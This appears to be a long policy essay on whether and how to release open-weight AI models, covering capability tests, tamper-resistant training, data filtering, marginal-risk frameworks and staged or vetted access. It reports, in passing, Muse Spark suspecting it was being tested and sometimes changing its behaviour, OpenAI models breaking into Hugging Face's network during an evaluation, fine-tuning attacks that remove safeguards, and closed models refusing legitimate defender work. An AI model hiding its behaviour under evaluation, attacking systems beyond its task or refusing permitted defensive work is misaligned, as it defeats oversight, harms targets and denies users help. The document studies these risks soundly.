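This comes close to a finding that Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release, but Meta assessed the model only for use in its own app. It examined a version that had never had safety training, but left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that users would not have the weights.

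Meta's test was therefore weaker than OpenAI's, but that matters less when the result is bad. An attacker with the weights could do at least as much as Meta's testers did, and perhaps more, so no further tests are needed to rule out an open release if the model is already too dangerous before anyone retrains it for harm. A pass would not have justified releasing Muse Spark openly, because the test didn't measure what the model could do after such retraining.

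The report also contains some evidence that withholding the weights protected less than the rating suggests. Muse Spark scored 50.0 on Meta's tests of the work needed to acquire, produce and deliver biological threats. One unnamed open model scored higher, at 56.3, although two others scored 25.0 and 29.0.

In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) extended the warning to cybersecurity, where Meta could not rule out high risk from the new version without its safeguards. On 15 October, the company published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, reports that the open model is based on version 1.2 with additional safety training. It can run on two linked Apple desktop computers, so users don't necessarily need a cloud provider.

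Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* reports a claim that the extra training makes the model harder to misuse, even without outside guardrails. That may be true of casual users, but a worst-case test should examine what the model can do after retraining. Meta promised in April to publish further reports on versions with different risks, and an open version qualifies. The most useful result to include would be the model's score on the chemistry, biology and hacking tests after a well-funded team has retrained it. Without that, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta removed the dangerous abilities or only made the model less likely to use them.

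Meta still keeps its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as the reasons the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology.

### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer could publish a capable model with less risk if its safeguards could survive retraining. Ordinary safety training changes the model too little for that. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. A small amount of further training can revive the abilities underneath.

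Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the abilities themselves hard to recover. One method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material without affecting that of ordinary material. Other methods attack the model during training so that the same kinds of attack are less likely to work later.

Researchers often measure resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps (single adjustments to the weights) that a safeguard survives. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack these defences, the best survive several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens. One step can use many examples, so these figures are not directly comparable. But outsiders have repeatedly broken defences that their inventors thought were strong, which is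 a good reason to let outsiders run part of any release test.

The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Developers are therefore reluctant to use them, because they lose customers if their model performs worse than a competitor's. Casper and colleagues think some improvement is possible, for instance by training against a wider range of attacks. They also accept that an attacker can undo any safeguard with enough data and training, so the realistic aim is to make the attack too much trouble for most people.

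### Removing hazardous material from the training data

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning a dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text stripped of material related to biological threats.

The filter first searched documents for listed words such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these words and stayed in. A small AI model then checked the rest and removed those it classified as hazardous. The strictest version skipped this second check and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

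The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects but much worse on the hazardous subject. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times better than the tamper-resistant training methods O'Brien and colleagues tried for comparison.

The filtering failed when the researchers included the missing information in the request. A model can use a fact it never learned if the user supplies a paper containing it or if the model can search the web. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the information. Filtering therefore protects best against people who cannot find the right documents themselves.

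Caution is also warranted because the models were small and there was not much knowledge to remove. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the questions on a public multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would have earned 25%. The attack also used only 300 million tokens, about one two-thousandth of the text used to train each model. Casper and colleagues estimate that attacks of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend at least ten thousand times as much, and nobody has shown that filtering would stop him. He would still have to collect suitable text, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how difficult that would be.

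Filtering seemed to work less well for OpenAI. The company had removed some harmful material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without halving the biology text. After they removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The most likely explanation is that a model can still learn a subject from half of the available text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of it. Their models were also much smaller than gpt-oss, whose size might have helped it learn from the text that remained.

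Casper and colleagues, who include the two main researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, conclude from existing studies that filtering works best for a whole field of science and less well for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as writing abusive text. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use the same knowledge, so removing it would also make the model less useful for finding and fixing flaws. That makes filtering most promising for biology, where a mistaken release could also do the most lasting harm. The encouraging result comes from the method's inventors, so a regulator should wait for outsiders to attack larger filtered models before relying on filtering.

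### How a test can mislead

Testers can most easily get a reassuring result by assuming a weak attacker. But even those who assume a strong one have to choose the learning rate, the training data and the length of training, and Casper and colleagues report that such choices can decide whether an attack succeeds. There is no agreed set of attacks to test, and trying every combination would cost too much. Most research has also focused on fine-tuning, although people can change a model in other ways. A developer should therefore publish what its testers tried and how much they spent, so that others can judge how thorough the tests were.

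Testers can also leave out tools that an attacker would use. In OpenAI's biology tests, most of gpt-oss's improvement came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. Without the browser, the model would have looked less capable than it was. Leaving out the browser would also make a filtered model look much safer than it is, because such a model can still use information it is given or looks up. Casper and colleagues know of no direct comparison, on complex real-world tasks, between a large model that already knows a subject and one that has to search for it.

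Some software that will make a model more dangerous may not exist yet when the developer tests the model. The weights stay the same after release, but people keep improving the programs that let a model use tools, remember its progress or divide a task among several copies. OpenAI's testers tried several additional methods on the hacking puzzles, and none added more than four percentage points. But the testers used fairly simple software, and Wallace and colleagues cite research in which more elaborate systems did better.

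A developer can allow for this by setting the stopping threshold below the level it considers dangerous. Suppose experts think a score of 60% on a hacking test would be dangerous, and expect better software to add ten points over the next two years. The developer should then withhold the weights if the model scores 50% or more. The size of the margin will always be partly a guess, but a developer that leaves it out is assuming that nobody will improve the software.

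A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found this awareness in Muse Spark more often than in any other model it had examined. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark wrote that it suspected a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% of samples from internal ones. Meta found signs that this had changed the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities. But it acknowledged that behavioural tests alone could not rule out that a model was sophisticated enough to make its results look credible. Private tests that look like ordinary work reduce this problem, and outsiders are well placed to write them.

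Some testing errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model with a web browser may find the published solution to a hacking puzzle, so OpenAI's testers blocked sites that contained such solutions. Multiple-choice questions can also exaggerate what a beginner could do in a laboratory with the model's help. If officials ignore these errors, they may keep a useful model from the public for no good reason.

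A deeper problem, according to Casper and colleagues, is that nobody can yet predict a model's abilities from its training data. Models sometimes infer facts that no single document states, so a dangerous ability might emerge from texts that are each harmless. Testers also cannot examine every derivative model that people will make after release, and many of these will be hard to trace. A test before release covers only the modifications that its designers thought of and had the resources to try, and the developer has to use those results to decide whether to release the model.

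## Compare the risk with what people can already do

Testing shows what a model can do, but an official also needs to know how much its release would change. If a beginner can already get the same help from a search engine or a model published last year, withholding the new one protects nobody. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues built their 2024 framework around this idea. Some readers took "marginal" to mean small, so the researchers replied on the blog AI Snake Oil that they meant additional risk, which can be large.

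How much risk an open model adds depends on the baseline for comparison, which can be the internet, closed models or open models already in circulation. Kapoor and colleagues allow any of these, but warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since users get around their safeguards too.

### The six steps

The table shows the framework's six steps and how Kapoor and colleagues applied them to two kinds of misuse in early 2024.

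| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and who is behind it | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to attack | Individuals or online groups target people they know, or public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have free automated tools and need only one flaw | People already used Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 such images |
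| 3. List existing defences | Layers of protection, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms remove known images |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Several real cases; fine-tuned models can depict a chosen person and need little skill |
| 5. Judge how easily society could defend itself | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws | Hard, because the models run on a phone |
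| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools than attackers, and use them | Models already released will stay in use |

Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk as low for software flaws and considerable for the images. But they thought it was too late to stop people from having image models, so instead of recommending that the models be withheld, they wanted authorities to act against the versions made specially for this abuse and the people who distribute the images. A high added risk therefore doesn't necessarily justify restricting weights, since another measure may work better.

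They also checked seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Those studies may still be right. But, for example, showing that a model describes dangerous pathogens accurately doesn't prove that it adds risk if the same facts are on the internet.

The framework alone can't determine whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no way to weigh added risk against added benefit, leaves out what people lose when a model stays closed, and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

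### The American policy of watching without restricting

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, used marginal risk to advise President Biden on open models. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from similar closed models, the risk from other technology such as search engines, and the risk from open models already released.

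NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out ever needing them. It therefore advised the government to leave developers free to publish weights while preparing to intervene. Officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds chosen in advance, and act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. They would watch the best closed models especially closely, since the abilities of those models tend to appear in open models later. Possible actions ranged from controls on dangerous materials to a ban on publishing certain weights.

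NTIA set no binding triggers, but it gave an example for the danger that AI lets more people make a weapon. Its two indicators are how much education someone would need to make the weapon with a model's help and how easily that person could buy the materials. The table shows what officials would consider restricting in each case. "Models" covers both open weights and access to closed models, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning through an API.

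| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
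| Specialist supplier, light rules | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, strict rules | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

NTIA's example never leads to restrictions on models if only people with relevant doctorates could make the weapon. If an average person could make it from strictly controlled materials, the only option listed is restricting models, presumably because the law already limits the materials.

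NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might come only after someone had released a model with the dangerous ability. Officials would therefore need to test closed models early and decide in advance how to respond, or monitoring would achieve no more than doing nothing.

### Biology: a trial with 153 beginners

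NTIA stated in 2024 that no model gave people more help with biological or chemical weapons than the internet did. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a real laboratory, whereas most earlier experiments had participants plan on paper.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Although these models were closed, switching off the classifiers makes the test a better guide to an open model without safeguards.

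For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues gave them goals, equipment and a list of supplies, but no instructions. The assessors didn't know who had used AI. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant finished all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

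Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 66 of every 1,000 beginners would succeed with the internet alone, that interval would mean between about 16 and 173 successes per 1,000 with AI. The trial therefore found no significant difference, but it doesn't rule out that AI helped or hindered people.

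Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. It also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis they added later, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes 1, which would mean no benefit, and an estimate planned in advance would be more convincing.

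In the trial, 73 of the 77 people with AI failed, which is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into capable virus makers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the view that beginners need to see laboratory work as well as read about it.

The trial cannot settle the question for 2026 models. The AI often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and a better model might make fewer of these mistakes. Less than a year later, Meta rated Muse Spark as high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards. The trial doesn't show how many more beginners would succeed with such a model, or how much AI would help a trained biologist.

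Hong and colleagues compared AI with no AI, but an official deciding on a release also needs to know what one more open model adds to those already available. The participants were given a laboratory and supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Governments can make the supplies harder to get by controlling dangerous materials and having DNA companies screen orders, whether or not they restrict model weights.

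### Cyberattacks: the tests of Kimi K3

Researchers can measure the added risk of cyberattacks more directly, because a model can carry out much of an attack by itself. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, days before Moonshot AI planned to publish the model's weights.

The two institutes first tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack, and earned credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32% and the open model GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. In the most serious outcome, an attacker can run any code, and those models achieved this for about 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did not achieve it for any.

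The institutes also tested the models on AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful closed models completed it in six and seven. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports that K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing in one set of challenges, but K3 had no confirmed successes on a harder set.

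Comparing K3 with the closed models on ability alone understates what the open model adds and may make it look harmless. The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards didn't stop the testers from developing attacks.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. They tested it on a simulated network with no defenders and a route deliberately built for the attack, so the result is weak evidence of how K3 would perform against a well-protected company. K3's overall cyber rating is less certain than other models' ratings because it is based only on the browser test.

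Because of this evidence, the low rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave in 2024 is out of date. They rated only the use of models to find security flaws, and assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically. Open models can now also build and carry out some attacks. Defenders can use K3 too, but a dental practice with no security staff is unlikely to do so before someone attacks it, so K3 adds a real risk for such targets.

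### When each release looks harmless beside the last

In November 2025, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found it "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Eight months later, K3 could sometimes take over a simulated network on its own. If officials compare each model only with the one before, they may never see an increase large enough to justify blocking a release, even as the total risk grows.

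| Baseline | Kimi K3's result | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed models without safeguards | 11.5 steps fewer on average | The release adds nothing |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 steps more on average | The release adds something |
| No AI | Completes one time in ten what takes a human expert about 20 hours | The release adds a lot |

Several works, including *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), compare this problem to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. A LessWrong forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, points out more bluntly that a developer can make its marginal risk as small as it likes by releasing models in smaller steps, and that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total risk rises by 10%.

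Small steps are also hard to measure. Suppose each new model raised a beginner's chance of completing Hong and colleagues' core tasks by a tenth of its previous value. After eight models, the success rate would more than double, from 6.6% to about 14%. A trial with 153 people would probably be too small to detect any single step.

The choice of baseline can also weaken the safeguards on closed models, because a badly protected open model could lead closed developers to lower their own protection. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that six companies' safety policies referred to risk relative to competitors' models, at least implicitly. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI promised to do so only if the overall risk did not rise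 meaningfully, to announce the change, and to stay more protective than the competitor. But Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can reliably judge whether the overall risk would rise, since attackers may not know about the competitor's model, may find it hard to switch, or may do more harm by using both.

One remedy is a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. The pre-AI baseline doesn't move, so officials can see the total increase in risk. But it doesn't show what a restriction would achieve. If ten public models already help with an attack, an eleventh looks as dangerous as the first when measured this way, even though withholding it would change little. Officials need the fixed baseline to decide how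 much to spend on defences, and the current one to decide whether a restriction would help.

An absolute ceiling on risk would block any release that exceeded it, no matter how dangerous existing models are. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a level of risk above which a company may not go ahead unless it reduces the risk or takes specified safety measures. Risk is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend on much besides the model, so developers mostly set limits on models' abilities instead. A company may also object that a ceiling is pointless once someone else has exceeded it. NTIA endorsed the marginal-risk approach but rejected the idea that existing unsafe systems make it wise to distribute another.

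Officials could also count cumulative effects by measuring each release against the last full review and keeping a running total. In the example above, they would notice the doubling by the eighth model. This approach requires a body that tests every important release, including foreign ones. It would also seem unfair to the developer of the eighth model, which might add no more than each of the seven before it.

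For harms that could kill thousands of people, a ceiling on abilities is the most practical choice, because an official can apply it to one model without knowing exactly what every other model adds. For phishing and other harms that society can absorb, the current baseline is usually enough, as long as someone repeats the comparison with the fixed baseline every year or so.

### Who should have to prove what

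When the evidence is as inconclusive as it was in the biology trial, whichever side has to prove its case will lose.

NTIA put the burden of proof on the government, writing that restrictions on access "should require significant evidence of risk". Buytaert agrees. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts the burden on developers, proposing that they make a model more open only as they demonstrate its safety. Seger and colleagues lean toward this second view.

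The sides disagree partly about whether it is worse to release a model too early or withhold it too long. A developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot recall a published one, which favours caution. People who fear concentration reply that waiting also does harm, because users become more dependent on a few firms and officials may keep extending a temporary restriction.

They also have different industries in mind. Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths. Software developers, by contrast, have usually been free to publish unless the state had a reason to stop them. Which comparison seems right depends largely on whether one thinks a model could soon kill as many people as an air crash, or more.

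Neither side's rule works well alone. Tests cannot prove that a model is safe, so requiring developers to fully prove safety would amount to a ban. If the government must instead prove that a model is dangerous, it may have nothing to test, because only the developer has the weights before release.

Dividing the burden of proof makes more sense. The developer should have to provide the evidence, including worst-case tests, since it has the model and chose to publish it. The law could spare small developers by requiring this only for models that outperform existing open ones or come close to a ceiling. The government should have to publish its reasons for any restriction and show that the restriction would reduce the risk despite the models already in circulation.

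Legislators should also decide in advance what happens if the evidence remains unclear. If society can absorb the worst plausible harm, the developer should be free to publish the weights. If the model might help a beginner cause mass deaths, the developer should keep the weights private for a fixed period while testing continues. The restriction should then end unless the government can justify renewing it.

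## Choose a form of access between closed and public

A developer that isn't ready to publish a model's weights can still host the model behind controls, offer it only to people it has vetted, send the weights to a few approved recipients, or publish them in stages or after a delay. These forms of access exclude different people and fail in different ways. Some failures are easy to miss, so officials should know beforehand which signs to look for.

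| Form of access | Whom it shuts out | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | People who need the full model now | Others build an equal model before the last stage, or the early stages give no warning | A rival release, or misuse that nobody saw at earlier stages |
| Structured access | People who need the weights or can't send their data to a host | Users get around the filters or distil the model | Unusual patterns in the request logs |
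| Vetted access | Small, foreign and little-known users | Impostors, resold accounts, careless contractors | Activity that doesn't fit the account's owner |
| Weights for approved recipients | People without a recognised institution | One recipient leaks a copy | Files on a public site, or no sign at all |
| Public release after a delay | Anyone who needs the weights before the date | The developer keeps postponing, or defenders aren't ready in time | Missed dates, or known flaws that nobody has fixed |

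### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights. In February it published only a version about a twelfth of that size, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied the smaller versions and looked for ways to detect their output.

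The delay had lost most of its effect before it ended, because in August two researchers from Brown University trained and published their own version of the full model. Releasing the smaller versions of a model first also depends on being able to predict from them what the largest can do. If only the largest version can write working cyberattacks, people will learn nothing about that danger from months of using the smaller ones.

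A developer can avoid this problem by giving the full model to more people in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, did this with GLM-5.3 because of its potential for misuse. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access, including through an API, and Z.AI published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The testers could therefore examine the same model that everyone would later get. But the stages did not make GLM-5.3 harmless, since Epoch AI found that it could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. A staged release protects people only if a bad result at one stage can stop the release from going further.

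### Structured access and approved downloads

Toby Shevlane proposed structured access in 2022 so that developers could prevent harmful use and stop users from escaping the limits by modifying or reproducing the model. An ordinary API does both imperfectly. Filters block some harmful requests, and users never receive the weights, but some of them can still distil the model or weaken its refusals through a fine-tuning service.

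An ordinary API also gives researchers too little access for some kinds of work, such as studying a model's internal workings. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, recommends sandboxes, which are isolated environments where researchers can experiment with a model without downloading it. If the developer allows it, researchers could run their own code there and take away only the results. But the developer decides which tools they get and may be able to watch what its critics do.

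Researchers who need their own copy could apply for one. *Beyond the Binary* bases this proposal on dbGaP, an American database of genetic and health data, and the UK Biobank, which stores British volunteers' health data. Both share data only with researchers they have approved, who must keep it secure. They are good evidence that institutions can vet applicants on a large scale. But a leak of weights has different consequences, because a single copy on a public site ends the restriction for everyone. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked this way a week after Meta offered them to researchers.

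A developer could put a different hidden mark in each recipient's copy to identify who leaked the model. Tse and colleagues describe marks that can survive changes to the weights, though a skilled person can defeat them. Even a perfect mark would only identify the culprit after the leak. Approved downloads therefore make sense for models whose leak would be harmful but tolerable.

### Vetted access for defenders

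In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave vetted defenders access to hacking abilities that they withheld from the public. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it through Project Glasswing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations.

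On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, an attack could affect over 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Choosing partners this way protects the most people per organisation, but it favours organisations that are already large.

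OpenAI's Daybreak programme sorts defenders by the work they do. CyberScoop reported that it launched in May with three levels, with the strictest identity checks and account oversight for the most permissive model. In August OpenAI introduced two new tiers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, members of Daybreak Blue can use general models to find flaws, analyse malicious software, respond to attacks and check fixes. Daybreak Red also covers offensive work, such as breaking into a client's network with permission to test its defences. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* reports that OpenAI limits Red to "trusted customer partners".

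The newest models come with the tightest conditions. According to a table on OpenAI's help pages, Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for them unless their organisation also has Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. OpenAI has good reason to be strict with its strongest models, but a security team that passes only the first check has to defend itself with an older model.

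### When the safeguards stop the defender

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face's network and spread through several groups of its computers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company investigated. Its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker with leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and code. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. They also avoided sending stolen passwords and other sensitive data to an outside company.

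Hugging Face's account confirms press reports that closed models refused to help, but it doesn't name those models or reproduce the refusals. Hugging Face also has an interest in the success of open models because it hosts them. Still, other defenders describe the same problem. A security practitioner told SC Media that he still uses Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly refuse to analyse attack code, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders face high refusal rates.

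Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) describes the break-in as an incident during a model evaluation. Justin Sherman (2026) observes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that American models had attacked an American company, which used a Chinese model in its defence. Keeping the weights closed had not prevented the attack, because OpenAI was running the models itself.

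Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an attack. Vetted access could help those who can't afford the machines. Daybreak Blue now covers incident response, so a company that already belongs to it should meet fewer refusals, though it would still have to send its data to OpenAI. A company that applies in the middle of an attack may get approval too late. If a government restricts open models as capable as GLM-5.2, it should make sure defenders can get emergency access to a closed one, even at weekends.

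### Where vetting breaks down

Identity checks can't show what someone will do, and they may not reliably confirm who someone is. Anthropic's claim that Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that a determined company can get around ordinary account checks. Stricter checks stop more impostors but also exclude honest people with little paperwork, such as a volunteer who maintains a widely used program.

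An approved customer may also resell access, as reportedly happened in Anthropic's case. A vetted security firm could do something similar by selling a service that passes its clients' questions to the model. The developer would then have checked the firm but not its clients. It might detect this if the firm sends far more requests than its staff could plausibly make. The developer can also forbid resale by contract and give each employee a separate login, so that it can cut off one person without cutting off the whole firm.

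A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, its first day, and kept using it, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an outside contractor, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg made the access public two weeks later. The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking, and according to Tech Brew (2026), Anthropic said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

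The episode shows a risk of vetted access, because Anthropic's checks on its partners did not stop someone at a supplier from letting others in. But the people let in had access only to a hosted model, not the weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off.

Vetting is also unfair to many defenders. The launch partners that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East names are all based in the United States. Tech Brew points out that the forum's members had Mythos before the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency did. After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 members, while Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so at most about one in a thousand of them had access. Members that sell security products also gain an advantage over smaller competitors. Foreign members depend on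 the US government as well as on the developer, as the American restrictions of June 2026 showed.

Some of this unfairness is unavoidable if the list is to stay short. A developer can reduce it by publishing its criteria, setting a deadline for decisions, giving reasons for refusals and letting an outsider hear appeals. It could also accept references from national cybersecurity agencies, which know the small firms in their own countries better than the developer does.

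### Delayed release and the safe-harbour trade

A developer can delay publication for a set period, keeping the weights private so that defenders can use the adaptation buffer. Meta did something like this with Muse Spark in 2026. But if the delay is voluntary, the developer can extend it whenever publication no longer suits its business.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, proposes a way to make developers keep to a release schedule. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and leading American developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would protect them from liability when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, they would get this protection only in exchange for regularly releasing capable open-weight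 models, each after an independent risk evaluation.

The institute wants American models to compete with Chinese ones. In the year to February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American models for 36.5%. The institute argues that businesses choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around. Regular releases would also let many hosts offer the same American model, which should push its price towards the cost of computing.

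The institute admits that the target is narrow, because each model must be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to its developer's intellectual property. The lag between open and closed models makes it narrower still. If open models are about four months behind, a developer that publishes its best model after six months will probably offer something worse than what people can already download. It would have to publish sooner, which gives defenders less time, or train a separate model for release.

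The trade has an advantage over a ban or a subsidy, since the public gets something in return for a legal privilege that large companies want. But a company might try to satisfy the schedule with weak models, which Congress could prevent by requiring each model to match the best open one already available. A company might also keep the privilege while its models repeatedly fail evaluations, which Congress could prevent by ending the privilege after a certain number of missed releases. Congress would also have to limit what the companies may discuss, because agreements on prices, customers or release dates would help a few firms control access.

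### Three proposals for matching models to access

Three recent proposals sort models into tiers and assign a form of access to each.

| | *Beyond the Binary* | *MAIAM* | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Most models | Models for learning, with limited abilities; some models for research | "Green" models, whose risk stays acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning |
| Intermediate access | Downloads for credentialed researchers, and sandboxes | Registration, identity checks and monitoring, which get stricter as ability rises | "Yellow" models get staged release, vetted access or an API |
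| Strictest treatment | No release if nobody can make it safe | Vetted organisations only, and no public weights | "Red" models stay unreleased until a new evaluation |
| What decides the tier | Safety thresholds that public institutes would help set | The highest of four ratings | A joint judgement of risk and society's defences |
| Who decides | The developer, under common standards | An independent body | The developer |

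*Beyond the Binary* is the least specific. It calls for AI safety institutes to develop thresholds with experts in fields such as biology, but gives no numbers. For a model above the thresholds, it would allow restricted downloads only if the model offers clear scientific benefits. That rule suits a model for designing medicines better than one for finding software flaws, because many of the people who need the latter are not scientists.

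*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain, is the easiest to apply. An independent body rates a model from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and proven safety (S). The model's tier is the highest of these ratings:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}.

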